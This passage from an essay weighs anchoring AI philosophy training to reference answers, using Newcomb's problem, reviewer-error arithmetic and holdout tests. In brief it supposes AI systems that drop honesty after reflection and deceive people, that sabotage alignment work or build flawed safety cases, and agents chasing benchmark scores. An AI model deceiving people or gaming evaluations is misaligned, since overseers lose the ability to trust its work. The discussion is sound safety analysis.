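Carlsmith's expectation about capability is open to doubt. Developers can improve a model's mathematics by checking proofs and its programming by running tests, but nobody has a good explicit account of what makes philosophy good. AI systems might therefore surpass people in most fields while their philosophy stayed poor or became distorted. By then, they might be able to build their own successors, and it could be too late for people to stop and correct the problem. The systems could in principle recognize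 this weakness and recommend a pause, but a system bad at philosophy might not see why the weakness mattered.

Disagreement about standards makes the problem harder. An analytic philosopher, who values explicit argument, and a phenomenologist, who studies experience, may each deny that the other's best work is good philosophy. If all the reference answers came from one tradition, training could make a model worse by the other's standards, though judges from the favored tradition would probably report an improvement.

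A false appearance of progress could also do harm by leading people to rely on models they shouldn't. Training against reference answers could easily create that appearance, because a model's scores can rise as its essays become more standard, even if it hasn't become better at handling unfamiliar problems.

Comparing models with philosophers could reveal some of this push toward standard positions. The PhilPapers survey asks professional philosophers for their views on many standard questions, including Newcomb's problem. If a model's sampled answers were much more one-sided than the philosophers' answers, the model would not reflect the disagreement in the field. But a model could match the survey perfectly by repeating known positions in the right proportions, without having any new ideas.

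*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a related argument about alignment research. Much of this research involves vague questions, and people find it hard to supervise AI systems' work on them. Even if the systems do not sabotage the work, they could produce a convincing case that a new system is safe, containing a critical error that neither they nor their human supervisors detect. People would then be confident in a dangerous system.

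Convergence on standard arguments would make AI reviewers more likely to miss the same flaws. Suppose five AI reviewers check a safety argument, and each has a 20% chance of missing its main flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all rely on the same few arguments and therefore make the same mistakes, all five miss it in 20% of cases, and the extra four reviewers add nothing. A variety of arguments therefore helps with finding mistakes as well as with having new ideas.

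### The case for anchoring

Most departures from standard views are mistakes. A student who claims to have refuted the case for two-boxing in a paragraph has usually misunderstood it, and the same is probably true of most models that make this claim. Training against reference answers strongly discourages such mistakes, and many of these answers became standard because people tested them against the alternatives.

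Rewarding unusual answers would require a very good judge. Suppose one unusual answer in a hundred is a real insight and the rest are mistakes, and a judge accepts 90% of insights and 10% of mistakes. Out of 1,000 unusual answers, it would accept 9 insights and 99 mistakes, so training would reinforce eleven mistakes for every insight. To accept as many insights as mistakes, the judge would have to accept fewer than 1% of mistakes. Judges without reference answers are too lenient even on questions of fact, so they are unlikely to meet that standard in philosophy.

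Predictable reasoning may also be safer. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that begins committed to honesty, reflects on it, decides that honesty is misguided or less important than something else, and starts to deceive people. A system that keeps to ordinary views about honesty is easier to trust. He points out that people don't need sophisticated philosophy to recognize the worst kinds of behavior, such as killing people or lying about one's motives. Developers therefore lose very little by holding a model to standard answers about such behavior.

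### Replies to the case for anchoring

Insights are rare, which is a good reason to check unusual answers but a weaker reason to train models not to give them. A person who reads a hundred essays can reject the 99 bad ones and keep the good one, but if training makes all hundred less probable, the person may never see the good one. Which policy is better depends on how much work checking takes and on who receives the answers. A patient who asks about a dose needs a reliable answer, while a researcher looking for ideas may accept many failures for one success. OpenAI's mathematical release shows that checking can take a lot of work even in a field with formal proofs.

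Weak judges are also a problem for anchored training. A judge that can't tell an insight from a confident mistake can't tell when the reference is mistaken either. Anchoring prevents the judge from rewarding many new errors, but it makes errors in the reference hard to detect, because answers that share them score highly. This matters more for contested questions, where the reference may be one side's best essay, than for settled ones.

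A model that is predictable on familiar questions may not be predictable on new ones. It can learn from examples that emotional blackmail is manipulative. Carlsmith imagines a much harder case, in which an AI system must judge an interaction involving a million bots and a data structure too complex to explain to a person. A model that had learned mainly to reproduce accepted conclusions would have none to draw on. It might fall back on cautious habits, which would support the case for anchoring, or it might apply a familiar rule that made no sense there. Only tests on unfamiliar cases could show which it would do.

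Developers might also be able to hold a model's conduct to strict standards while letting it discuss ideas freely. A model can explain a new argument against honesty without lying, just as a philosophy teacher can defend a view that she would never act on. But training on one kind of task often changes behavior on others. Rewarding bold arguments could affect the model's conduct, and strict training on conduct could make it argue more timidly, so developers would need to test whether the two can be kept separate.

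### Reference answers as tests instead of rewards

A developer can use a reference answer without rewarding agreement with it, and the alignment experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how this might work. Their agents tried to improve their scores on several benchmarks, while the researchers kept another benchmark hidden to check whether the improvement was real. The researchers also used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to study further, so their final test was a separate behavioral audit that they did not use for selection.

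For Newcomb's problem, a developer could follow the same plan:

1. Reward essays for describing the problem accurately, reasoning validly and answering the best objection.
2. Keep good one-box and two-box references out of training.
3. Sample essays at regular intervals and compare them with both references.
4. If many essays depart from both, ask philosophers to read them before changing the reward.

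Agreement with the textbook argument would then be better evidence of good reasoning, because a model that reached it without being rewarded for doing so would probably have learned something about how to reason. If the reward depended on that argument, agreement would show only that the training had worked. Disagreement would prompt a closer look instead of an automatic penalty. An essay that got the rules of the problem wrong would clearly fail, but one that used the simulation argument might succeed.

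The references would still influence the model if the developer chose the version that agreed with them most, but much less than if they were used as a direct reward. Choosing one of ten versions conveys at most 3.3 bits of information about the references, while a reward based on them can affect every update. But a developer who repeated the choice many times, or adjusted the training after each test, would gradually make the references a training target again.

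Holding the references back also gives up a useful training signal, like the one that improved the rubrics for medical questions. The developer would lose less by doing this in philosophy, where agreement with a standard answer matters less. But the developer would still need a judge to decide whether an essay reasons validly, and that judge might favor familiar arguments even without a reference.
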